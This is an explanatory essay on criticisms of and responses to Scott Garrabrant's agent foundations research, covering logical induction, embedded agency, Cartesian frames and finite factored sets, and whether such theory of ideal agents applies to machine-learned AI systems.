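# Criticisms of Scott Garrabrant's agent foundations work, and the responses

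## Garrabrant's research and the objection to it

Scott Garrabrant is a mathematician known for his work on agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical theory of what agents are and how they should reason and decide. The theory is meant as groundwork for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. In this literature, an agent is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them towards some goal. Garrabrant earned a doctorate in combinatorics at UCLA, according to a podcast interview by Daniel Filan (AXRP, episode 9, 2021), and then joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of highly capable AI. He stayed until the end of June 2024, when his team left to work independently, as MIRI (2024) had announced. Critics writing around 2017 mostly refer to the core of the agent foundations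 programme by MIRI's earlier name for it, "highly reliable agent design".

Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Paul Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a sequence of essays on one such approach, includes an essay titled "Prosaic AI alignment". The rationale is that people may well build very capable AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that someone should prepare for that case. Engineers build this kind of system by adjusting an enormous number of parameters until the outputs score well, not by writing down rules of reasoning. Anyone who expects AI to keep being built that way will want to know what a theory of ideal reasoning is for, which is hard to judge without some idea of what Garrabrant's theory contains.

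### Logical induction

Probability theory works well for a coin toss that nobody has seen but badly for the 87,653rd digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows logically from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". Under the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a reasoner who obeyed those laws perfectly would be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any of the arithmetic. No person or computer reasons this way. Uncertainty about the digit is logical, meaning that more thinking would remove it without any new observation of the world.

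Logical induction is a method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a stock market, in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it must both buy and sell, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents a share. The reasoner posts new prices every day while a slow "deductive process" runs alongside it. In the original paper's standard example, this process lists, on day *n*, every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. A good reasoner should price theorems accurately before they appear on the list.

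The logical induction criterion treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires only that no efficient trader *exploit* the market. A market that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor. A trader is a betting strategy that looks at the price history each day and issues orders to buy and sell, and it is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the day number. Each day, the trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of "true" and "false" consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, which means it makes unbounded profit while risking only a bounded loss.

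Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on the list on day 40, the trader has spent $20 by then, which is the most it could have lost. Every later share costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows without limit and the prices fail the criterion.

Late digits of pi make a better test because they take a lot of computation to find. If they are hard to predict, a logical inductor will come to price "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" at about 10 cents for large *n*, without anyone programming in the 10%. Roughly speaking, if the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling repeatedly, as long as they kept few enough bets open at a time to cap the loss, since only about one share in ten would pay out.

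The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. The construction sets prices at which a given trader makes no trades, then merges more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices against it in the same way. This is complicated by sentences that refer to their own price, such as "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents". A trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 or above leaves no price at which the market can settle. The construction therefore admits only traders whose orders vary continuously with the price. An order that changes continuously from buying to selling must pass through zero, and the market can settle at the price where it does.

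### Embedded agency

A logical inductor has limited time to think, which is one way real reasoners fall short of the textbook ideal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey first posted in 2018, describes several others. Embedded agency is the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world.

Abram Demski, then also at MIRI, and Garrabrant explain embedded agency with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, interacts with it only through the controller, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and her head is too small a part of that environment to hold an accurate model of all of it.

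For Alexei there is already a good theory. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, weighs every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not itself computable, so it could never turn up inside one of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant want for Emmy the sort of understanding that AIXI gives of Alexei, and they split what is missing into four areas:

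- Decision theory: how an agent can compare its possible actions when its own choice is just another fact about the world, and only one of those actions will ever happen.
- Embedded world-models: how an agent can make useful models of a world much bigger than itself.
- Robust delegation: how an agent can create a successor more intelligent than itself and still have the successor serve the original goals.
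- Subsystem alignment: how an agent can avoid containing parts that work towards goals of their own.

They stress that the four are entangled, and that the list is a convenience.

The decision-theory problem can lead a program to choose the worse of two options. Suppose a program must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If a proof of this sentence exists, the program finds it and takes the $5. The sentence is then true, because the program gets $5 and the condition in the second half is never met. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and the program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a result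 in logic from 1955, whenever one can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true, one can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time to search, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

Nobody would build a machine like this one, but the example is meant to show that "what would happen if I did the other thing?" has no agreed meaning for an agent that can work out what it will do. Research on such failures continues. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, try to state exactly the commonly asserted failures of AIXI as an embedded agent and prove that they occur.

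### Cartesian frames

If Emmy has no fixed boundary between herself and the world, a theory of Emmy needs a way to draw the boundary in different places and compare the results. A Cartesian frame does roughly this. It is a table of an agent's options against its environment's options, with the resulting world in each cell. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines it as a set *A* of acts, a set *E* of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an act and a state.

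One example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A very good predictor has put a large prize in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | the prize | nothing |
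| Take both boxes | the prize and $1,000 | $1,000 |

So far this is a textbook decision matrix, and "Cartesian Frames" presents it as a generalisation of one. The new part is a calculus for relating tables to each other. Its basic tool is the *morphism*, a pair of functions between two frames. One function maps each act in the first frame to an act in the second, and the other maps each environmental state of the second back to a state of the first. Matching acts in matching states must give the same world. In the paper's example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway in three kinds of weather, then discovers a third road through the countryside. A morphism runs from the two-row table to the three-row table because the driver can still do everything they could before, with the same results.

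The authors use morphisms to define a subagent, such as the sales department of a corporation, or a person who has made a commitment and so has fewer options than before. In any single frame, though, the agent remains formally separate from the environment and free to pick any row. Emmy's predicament arises only when one moves between frames.

### Finite factored sets

A table of this kind does not represent time. Garrabrant's next framework, factored sets, derives time from something more basic. A factored set is a set of possible worlds described by independent factors, so that choosing one value for each factor determines exactly one world.

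The question "What is the first bit?" sorts the four worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11 into {00, 01} and {10, 11}. "What is the second bit?" sorts them into {00, 10} and {01, 11}. Any group from the first sorting shares exactly one world with any group from the second, so the two questions are a factorization of the four worlds.

A variable is any question one can ask about the worlds. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines a variable's *history* as the smallest set of factors whose values determine the answer.

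| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| First bit | {first bit} |
| Second bit | {second bit} |
| Whether the two bits match | {first bit, second bit} |

Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. The first bit is orthogonal to the second, but not to the question of whether the two match. One variable is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, so each bit comes before the question of whether they match. "Before" here means roughly that one variable depends only on factors the other also depends on, and it doesn't refer to time.

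The order depends on the choice of factors. The same four worlds can also be factored into "first bit" and "whether the bits match", because those two answers together determine one world. Under that choice, the second bit becomes the derived variable, with both factors in its history, so it comes after the first bit. Much of Garrabrant's paper is about how far someone who isn't given the factors could infer such an order from statistical data.

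On AXRP, Garrabrant linked factored sets to Emmy through the problem of loops. A Go player forecasts what a move will lead to, the forecast shapes the move, and the move brings about the result. If the forecast is a rough copy of the result, it also seems to depend on the result, so the causal arrows form a circle. Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, the standard tool, do not permit circles, and the part of Pearl's theory that Garrabrant builds on has little room for variables that are functions of one another. In a factored set, a coarse description of something never comes after a finer description of the same thing, because it cannot need more factors. The forecast can therefore come before the result and still be a rough copy of it. Garrabrant put this forward as a hope. He granted to Filan that real forecasts are often wrong, in which case they are not strictly functions of the outcome and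 the definitions fit them less closely.

### Four complaints in one

The general objection to this work is that it is too idealised to help with AI systems produced by machine learning. The objection is nearly impossible to answer as stated, because it combines at least four claims that require different evidence.

One objection to the mathematics itself is that the theorems guarantee too little. Garrabrant and colleagues concede a fair amount of this, writing that the properties of their algorithm hold "either asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit". An asymptotic guarantee shows that a property eventually holds, but not when.

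A critic could drop that objection and still hold that the theory will not describe trained systems. Even if a logical inductor reached sensible prices within a minute, it would still be unclear whether anything inside a large neural network corresponds to a trader's bets, a frame or a factor. The answer depends on what training produces, so it cannot be derived from theorems about ideal reasoners.

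Critics also object to the method, saying that nobody can test the work. A theory may be true of trained systems even if no one knows how to check it. At least one practitioner accepts part of the description behind this objection. The essay *Agent foundations* says the aim is to understand a phenomenon in the real world, but "our methods are almost exclusively mathematical". The practitioner does not consider this a defect, arguing that what makes something an agent does not depend on what it is made of.

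The last objection is that the theory will arrive too late. Someone can hold this view and still admire all the theorems. When MIRI announced that it was parting with the team, it praised their "stellar work" but cited its leaders' growing doubt that such research would yield significant results in time.

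## What the theorems promise about real systems

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction from the 1960s that weighs hypotheses much as AIXI weighs environments. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, but its basic recipe (consult many experts, reward accuracy, penalise complexity) is now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope their algorithm will be useful in a similar way. Engineers who build a system that reasons about programs, or about itself, will have to take shortcuts, and they should find it easier to make the system reliable if they can relate those shortcuts to an ideal algorithm that provably behaves well. This hope depends on whether an approximation could share the good behaviour that the theorems prove.

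### When the market closes a hole

Rob, a blogger who is probably the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, argued in an essay on Tumblr that the logical induction criterion requires too little. His complaint was about the criterion, not the slowness of the algorithm. He defended the essay in a 2017 forum thread, *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, against several people who had a higher opinion of the theory.

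Suppose the market keeps underpricing some family of theorems, so that a trader who notices can profit. The criterion guarantees that the market will eventually correct these prices, but it sets no deadline. A market can satisfy the criterion even if the correction takes billions of years.

With many holes, the difference between pointwise and uniform convergence also matters. Suppose the market closes hole number *k* on day 10^*k*. Convergence is pointwise because every hole eventually closes, but it is not uniform because there is no day by which all of them have closed. On day one million, six holes are closed and infinitely many are open. Rob's point was that the criterion guarantees only pointwise convergence. The construction in the paper works the same way, because the supertrader takes in traders from an endless list and only the first *n* of them have any influence on day *n*. Someone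 looking at the prices on a given day cannot tell from the criterion whether the market has yet taken account of the trader they care about.

Rob compared two ways of finding the root of an equation. Newton's method uses the slope of the curve to get from one guess to the next. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is within about two millionths of the root. The other method tests all the fractions in an arbitrary order, one at each step, and keeps the best so far. It also converges on the root, but the first trillion fractions may all be nowhere near it. A proof of convergence alone would not show that only Newton's method is useful.

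The thread also includes a thought experiment in which the algorithm stops adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3, an exponential tower of more than seven trillion 3s. Nobody will live to see this change a price. Yet the altered market fails the criterion, and Rob concluded that it therefore loses all the guarantees. If an engineer can make the theorems inapplicable without affecting any output that anyone will ever see, it is hard to see how the theorems could be the reason to trust that output.

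Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who had written a paper applying the same idea to forecasting, thought that this exaggerated the damage. Traders up to the cut-off still cannot exploit the altered market, and any particular guarantee depends only on particular traders. One trader is enough to ensure that the market comes to price a given sequence of theorems within a cent of a dollar. Rob replied that the paper offers infinitely many guarantees and that the altered market keeps only finitely many. That is true, but Kosoy's argument is stronger, since nobody needs infinitely many guarantees. She also thought the root-finding comparison unfair, because listing the fractions will obviously work in the end, whereas it took real mathematics to show that any algorithm could meet the logical induction criterion.

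The thought experiment still shows that the order of the traders matters. If only the early part of the list can have an effect in practice, the outcome depends on which traders come early, and the paper allows any order that a computer can generate. Rob's essay likened the algorithm to an "author-bot" that prints every possible string of characters in an arbitrary order. Kosoy responded by proposing to rank traders by the length of their programs, on the usual grounds that simple patterns are more likely to be useful. Rob was interested, and said that whether methods of this kind work would depend on results about some such good ordering. Kosoy did not have those results and did not know, for example, whether the choice of programming language in which to measure length would make much difference to the market.

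### How long to wait for a good price

A commenter whom Kosoy addresses as Alex raised a harder problem. The price of each sentence approaches a final value, but no computer program can work out how long it will take to get close.

To see why, suppose such a program existed. One could take any sentence, wait until its price was certain to be within 25 cents of its final value, and label it "yes" if the price was above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. Because provable sentences end up at a dollar and disprovable ones at zero, this would separate all the provable sentences of arithmetic from all the disprovable ones, which logicians have shown no program can do.

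Alex granted that the paper contains subtler results about prices that have not yet settled, such as recognising patterns among theorems before the proofs arrive. But these results also hold only "eventually", with no date given. Alex thought an asymptotic result is encouraging when similar results tend to come with good performance at realistic sizes. A practical algorithm may well follow one that takes *n*^12 steps, but nobody expects much practical use from an exponential algorithm for a problem known to have no fast solution. Alex considered logical induction to be like the second case, except that the obstacle is computability itself and not just speed.

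The impossibility proof is sound, and Garrabrant and colleagues list "uncomputable convergence bounds" among the drawbacks of their method. But the proof applies to every method whose probabilities settle on logically consistent values, so it gives no reason to prefer a rival with the same aim. Kosoy responded that she cared less about formal logic than about forecasting. Rob thought the lack of deadlines was, if anything, worse for forecasting. Rob seems to be right, because a forecast is of little use if nobody knows when it will become good.

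### Counting mistakes instead of days

Kosoy's main reply was that critics were asking for something no learner can have. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first million days, no method can tell them apart before then. An ordinary Bayesian learner also learns more slowly when it initially gives the true hypothesis little weight, and people take longer to notice a complicated pattern than a simple one.

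Another defender in the discussion explained why a uniform deadline is impossible for logical inductors. If six consecutive digits of pi are too far along for the market to have computed, it has no basis for favoring any of the million possibilities and will price each at about a millionth of a dollar. A trader whose program happens to contain the right answer can then multiply its money by a million. Such traders exist for every date, so whatever deadline is chosen, some trader can still do well after it.

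What one can do is limit how much any given trader will ever win. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state such a limit as a theorem, but it follows from two of their lemmas. In their construction, the *k*th trader on the list, playing with a budget of *b* dollars, gets a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*). The tenth trader with a $10 budget therefore has a weight of 2^−20, or about one in a million. The supertrader places everyone's bets at once, scaled down by these weights. The limit comes out as follows:

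- The market chooses prices at which the supertrader can gain at most 50 cents on day one, 25 cents on day two, and so on, so it never gains more than $1 in total.
- Each trader has to stop before it loses more than its budget. After scaling, all the other traders together can therefore cost the supertrader at most $2.
- The scaled-down winnings of the tenth trader can therefore never exceed $3, and its actual winnings can never exceed $3 × 2^20, or about $3.1 million.

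Suppose this trader specialises in a family of theorems that the market wrongly prices at 50 cents, and buys one share each time. Each share eventually earns it 50 cents, so it can exploit this mistake at most about 6.3 million times. This is a guarantee about finite behaviour, like those that researchers in online learning (the study of algorithms that predict and learn step by step) routinely prove.

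The limit still sets no date by which the market's mistakes must end. With $10 to start with, the trader can afford only 20 unresolved bets at first, and then it must wait for proofs before betting again. If the proofs come slowly, the mistakes can continue for any length of time, and the market loses nothing on the ones the trader cannot afford to bet on. The limit also depends heavily on the order of the list. Moving the same trader from tenth place to hundredth raises the limit from $3.1 million to about $4 × 10^33.

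By the end of the thread, the two sides were fairly close. Kosoy accepted that there is "a relevant sense" in which the criterion is too weak by itself, but defended it as a necessary step towards stronger results. Rob allowed that the supertrader might inspire good practical algorithms, but did not think the theorems made this more likely. The defender who had ruled out a uniform deadline used logical induction in research, but still thought it unlikely that any practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor. One reason is that the published algorithm finds each day's market prices by going through every possible set until it reaches one that works.

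The criterion also looks too strong in one respect. A logical inductor satisfies it, but a reasoner that used the inductor's final prices from the first day would not. Take an endless series of statements that the axioms leave completely open, like coin flips that nobody will ever see. For some sequence of answers, the final price of "the first *n* answers are these" is at most 2^−*n* for every *n*. A trader can buy one such share for every *n* at a total cost of no more than $1. In the possible world where the whole sequence is correct, every share pays $1 and the profit has no limit. No theorem ever rules that world out, so the criterion counts the profit and the reasoner fails. Researchers have looked at a relaxed criterion that avoids this problem, but as far as they have reported, it makes little difference to which general-purpose methods qualify.

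### Time order from a table of percentages

Garrabrant has his own reservation about logical induction. In Filan's interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he explained that the theory takes time for granted and that he did not yet know what time was. Factored sets are meant to fill that gap. A result he calls the fundamental theorem connects them to data by showing that two variables are orthogonal, meaning they share no factors, exactly when they are statistically independent under every way of assigning probabilities to the factors.

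Suppose that someone observes two bits many times and finds these frequencies:

| World | Frequency | Do the bits match? |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1% | yes |
| 01 | 9% | no |
| 10 | 81% | no |
| 11 | 9% | yes |

The first bit is 0 in 10% of cases, and the bits match in 10% of cases. Both happen in 1% of cases, which is 10% of 10%, so the first bit is independent of whether the bits match. It is not independent of the second bit, which is 0 in 82% of cases. If the two bits were independent, both would be 0 in 8.2% of cases, but both are 0 in only 1%.

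The argument assumes the independence is no accident, so that the first bit and the match share no factors. Anyone who knows the second bit and whether the bits match can work out the first bit. Every factor in the first bit's history must therefore appear in the history of the second bit or of the match. Since none of them appear in the match's history, they must all appear in the second bit's. That makes the first bit earlier than the second, by Garrabrant's definition. The same argument puts the match before the second bit.

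Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, went through an example of this type in his *Alignment Newsletter* and pointed out that it gets a causal order from observation alone, in the kind of case that Pearl's diagrams handle badly, where one variable is an exact function of two others. The result is elegant but fragile. Suppose one percentage point moves from 10 to 00, which adds about one extra 00 in a hundred observations. The frequencies of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are then 2%, 9%, 80% and 9%. The first bit is now 0 in 11% of cases and the bits match in 11%, but both happen in 2% of cases instead of the 1.21% that independence requires. No two of the three variables are independent any longer, so the argument no longer applies.

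In practice, a researcher has to decide when two variables are close enough to independent. Garrabrant told Filan that the method, like Pearl's, makes most sense for a trial that one can repeat "an obnoxious number of times". He was more excited about uses in embedded agency that don't need probabilities.

Exact independence can also mislead. If both bits are fair coins, each of the four worlds has a frequency of 25%, and the first bit, the second bit and whether they match are pairwise independent. Treating this independence as orthogonality leads to a contradiction, because any factor behind the first bit would have to lie behind the second bit or the match, yet could lie behind neither. Shah treats the fair coin as an accident that arises because 50% is a special number. Garrabrant made the same assumption about special numbers in general, but Filan pressed him on it. A computer that assigns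 probabilities can output only computable numbers, which are prone to a whole class of coincidences that the theory sets aside. Garrabrant agreed that this was a problem. He suggested fixing it by adding symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that two bits are interchangeable, though he expected that the fundamental theorem would not carry over in its existing form.

### Finite sets and very large ones

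The theory covers only finite sets, and Garrabrant gave Filan two reasons. One is that the fundamental theorem fails for some infinite sets, such as the set of all infinite strings of 0s and 1s, with one factor for each bit. The questions "Is the string all 0s?" and "Is it all 1s?" both depend on every factor, so they are not orthogonal. But if the bits are independent, at least one of these two strings must have a probability of zero, so the questions count as independent under every such assignment of probabilities.

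The definition of a history also fails. Whether an infinite string contains finitely many 1s doesn't depend on its first bit, its first million bits, or any other finite set of its bits. One can always discard more factors, so there is no smallest set that determines the answer.

This hardly matters for analysing a computer program, since a digital computer has finitely many states. Size is a more serious obstacle. Garrabrant noted that ten yes-or-no facts already give 1,024 possible worlds, and that the number of variables one can define on 1,024 worlds is "obnoxiously huge". A large neural network has far more than 1,024 states. Garrabrant had a couple of proofs of concept for inferring time order and hoped that someone would write a program to search for more.

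Garrabrant saw a possible connection to neural networks. Suppose that a number is either 0 or 1 and is coloured either blue or green. Call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. If number and colour are independent, the arithmetic from the table of bits marks colour as basic and grue as derived. Someone who studies a network neuron by neuron may be working with concepts like grue, which mix simpler things that the right factors would separate. He added that nobody would apply his mathematics to this directly.

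Shah said that the goal was to do causal inference with features that a system has learned, and to apply the results to embedded agency, but that beyond a few small examples "we actually haven't done that yet". Garrabrant and several co-authors later developed the theory in *Factored Space Models* (2024), which presents it as an alternative to causal graphs when some variables are exact functions of others. For example, an object's position in an image is a function of the pixels. Their central theorem again concerns independence under every distribution that fits the factors, so someone who has data from only one distribution must still assume that its independences are not coincidences.

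### Cartesian frames

Cartesian frames have attracted little specific criticism, and the most pointed comes from Garrabrant himself. He told Filan that he finished the work unsatisfied because the table of acts and environmental states itself seemed to need an explanation. Treating worlds as combinations of an agent's choice and an environment's state assumes that either could change without the other. He wanted to derive that independence from something simpler, and the attempt led him to factored sets.

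In a factored set, Garrabrant counts one variable as a subagent of another if the first is orthogonal to the world given the second, meaning that it has no further connection to the world. For example, a committee member is a subagent of the committee if the member affects the world only through the committee's decisions. But orthogonality is symmetric, so the world is also orthogonal to the member given those decisions, and the definition makes the world a subagent of the committee too. Filan found this strange and asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would prevent it. Garrabrant said that one could add a restriction, but he saw no good reason to, since he was trying to avoid deciding which variables are agents. He also said he felt "a little more confused" about how to define an agent than he had before factored sets.

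## Whether a theory of ideal agents would apply to trained systems

Garrabrant also has doubts about whether his work will make AI safer. He told Filan that much of its value would come from "trying to become less confused about agency", and that he sometimes feels he should do something else. At other times he looks at a more practical question and finds that he needs to answer the abstract ones first.

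His example was myopia. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had been thinking about AI systems that pursue only short-term goals, which could be useful for safety. Filan asked why one couldn't build a system that cares about the next ten seconds of clock time. Garrabrant replied that nobody can look at a system and tell whether it is optimising for the next ten seconds, because nobody can tell in general what a system is optimising for. When he tried to work out what myopia means, he wanted a better notion of time and of the boundary between an agent and its environment.

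Garrabrant made his strongest case for factored sets on similar grounds. People who oversee an AI system need to know which concepts it uses, and the grue example suggests that factored sets could help pick out good ones. Filan objected that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the ones a system uses. The two problems coincide only if training tends to produce concepts that factor neatly, and Garrabrant offered no evidence that it does.

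Demski and Garrabrant end "Embedded Agency" with the worry that the usual concepts of agency stop working once the agent is part of the world, and that developers who still rely on those concepts will not understand what they are building. They deny that each of their puzzles corresponds to a way an AI might fail. They do not expect a machine's poor counterfactual reasoning to cause a disaster, or anyone to write an AI in second-order logic. They grant that evolution produced human brains by brute force, without understanding any of this. The theory may therefore be unnecessary for making a capable system, but they argue that people need it to be confident in one.

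### Four ways a theory could help

"Becoming less confused" could mean several things. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separated four arguments that defenders and critics had been conflating.

| Argument | What the research has to deliver |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that is useful for safety, with no claim to be better than other research |
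| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency, even if no exact theory comes of them |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI that people understand |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to foresee roughly how any advanced AI will act, however people built it |

Every argument for this research except incidental utility comes with the much bolder claim that nobody will align highly capable AI without it. A critic can therefore reject the other three at once by showing that safety work on ordinary machine learning would be enough.

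Garrabrant's own statements are closest to deconfusion. Demski has gone further, saying he expects people will eventually be able to build agents "from the ground up", which is precise specification. But a recipe for one well-understood AI is not much help with a neural network already trained by other means. Helping with such a network would take prediction, and Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for that, though John Wentworth, who is outside MIRI, had. Defenders of the work who expect machine learning to remain dominant must therefore either hope that clearer concepts carry over to trained networks or aim for a much more ambitious theory than MIRI had promised.

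### Momentum or fitness

The more ambitious arguments assume that an exact theory exists. According to *Something like realism about rationality* on Issa Rice's wiki, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo coined the phrase "realism about rationality" for this assumption in September 2018, and people have since disagreed about what the debate is over.

Ngo thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. A realist about rationality thinks it is like momentum, which physicists can define in a short equation and prove things about. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can calculate an organism's fitness from a handful of traits, because it depends on the whole body, all the genes and the environment. Human reasoning is messy, and so are neural networks, which were the closest thing to it that anyone had built.

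Vanessa Kosoy argued that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, should lead us to expect realism. Ngo was not convinced that minds must be simple just because they can understand simple physics. He pointed out that mathematics can analyse noughts and crosses but is much more complicated than the game.

By 2020 Ngo had come to think the real question was how much the limiting case of perfect intelligence reveals about the AI that people will actually build. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining extreme speeds, but it is hard to say what perfect fitness would be (living for ever, or having endless offspring?), and Ngo doubted that thinking about it would have led anyone to the theory of evolution. He considered logical induction a study of a limiting case.

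Demski replied that he too thought rationality was more like fitness, and that this hardly affected the value of the work. He had already written in 2018, in a remark that Rice and Manheim quote, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world". Biologists have no formula for the fitness of a particular animal, but the theory of evolution explains a great deal about why animals are as they are. Demski wanted a similar theory for agents. He also thought Ngo had logical induction backwards. Bayesian decision theory had supplied the perfect reasoner, and logical induction was an attempt to make it more realistic by making it computable and letting it be unsure about mathematics. Logical induction is still highly idealized, because its guarantees set no limit on how long they take to hold.

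Rohin Shah, who joined the discussion, doubted that anyone could build much on a theory as inexact as Demski's. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can count on getting the sum and ignore the circuits underneath. Such layers almost never fail, so people can stack them from logic gates up to search engines. A less exact theory can support about one step. For instance, evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but Shah didn't think people could build many further inventions on that kind of explanation. He expected a theory of rationality to yield some interesting remarks about AI systems and little more, since MIRI's research was several steps away from machine learning. He admitted that his own kind of safety research was no more exact, but it was about existing systems, so one step was enough.

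Demski answered that biologists had built on fitness, for example in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. He also denied that safety requires exact predictions. A good argument that a computer is secure, he said, needs only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and not a detailed model of the attacker. Shah responded that those assumptions must be about the system somebody builds, and that nobody can become confident in them from an inexact theory several steps removed from that system.

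Shah had the stronger argument about trained networks. A security argument about a network has to include at least one true statement about what the network does, and Demski did not show how his theory would provide one. Shah's objection is weaker against deconfusion, because researchers who study networks directly might take a clearer concept from the theory and use it in a single step. Both men doubted that the theory would be ready in time to affect real systems, but Demski kept working on it, mostly because he thought the chances of aligning AI without it were very poor.

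Ngo later came to hold a view very close to the realism he had criticised, and now thinks that people should treat subjects such as sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he adds that "the principles of agency are scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. Because he was a prominent sceptic, his change of mind is some reason to look for a general theory of agency. It gives little support to Garrabrant's approach, since studying economies and governments is very different from proving theorems about ideal reasoners.

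### What outside reviewers thought

Even an exact theory might be useless for systems built by machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, looked into this in 2016 before deciding how much money to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for its best recent results and received five. Garrabrant co-authored two of the papers, and another result was logical induction, then unpublished. Eight academics and four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, took part in the review, but only Christiano and an Open Philanthropy officer, Daniel Dewey, assessed logical induction.

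The reviewers considered most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, but recommended $500,000.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one adviser objected that "Inductive Coherence", an earlier paper by Garrabrant and colleagues on probabilities for mathematical statements, confuses safety with perfection. The adviser argued that a system can miss some pattern and still be perfectly safe if it is appropriately uncertain, and that meeting the paper's standard doesn't rule out danger, because the standard allows a system to be certain of something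 false as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time.

The adviser preferred research like the correction of a flaw in Q-learning, a common method for training game-playing systems. Finding and fixing the flaw didn't require a general theory of reasoning. Q-learning estimates how good each available move is and treats the highest estimate as the value of the best move. But the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, so the system becomes overconfident. A variant called double Q-learning corrects this by using one set of estimates to choose the move and another to value it, and it improved the performance of real systems.

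MIRI (2016) responded that the reviews were mostly what it had predicted. It had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made real progress. That may be true, but reviewers would also be unimpressed by research that had made no progress, so the prediction does little to support the work.

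### Dewey's three numbers

Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories are unsatisfactory, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they have no account of what it is doing. But he doubted that "highly reliable agent design" would provide that account.

Dewey could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone explain, fix or design a real AI system. The obvious candidates were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, but the best evidence he had for them was that two accomplished machine-learning researchers had found AIXI inspiring. A neural network that predicts its next input could in principle be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but Dewey suspected that this description would be too remote from the network's workings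 to show how the network might fail.

He put rough figures on his doubts:

- **25%** was his chance that the theory would be applicable to early advanced AI systems.
- **20%** was his chance that a mature version of it would significantly help people build aligned AI, supposing that they did little other alignment research. It is lower than 25% because the work had won so few advocates among AI researchers.
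- **10%** was his chance that a mature version would still help significantly if people also did a reasonable amount of other alignment research. Dewey thought this was the figure that mattered for funding.

Both the 20% and the 10% are conditional on the research reaching maturity, so the chance that it would succeed and also help must be lower than 10%.

Dewey saw a weakness in his argument based on the lack of advocates. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, so AI researchers might be overlooking good work in the same way. He didn't think they were, partly because the advisers who knew MIRI's ideas well were also unenthusiastic.

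Dewey lowered his figure from 20% to 10% because of a rival approach, in which developers train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could reach a harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. Dewey relied on Christiano's argument that the system need not understand people perfectly, because even a very crude model of human wishes is enough to work out that the user does not want to die, and a roughly accurate system will ask when it is unsure.

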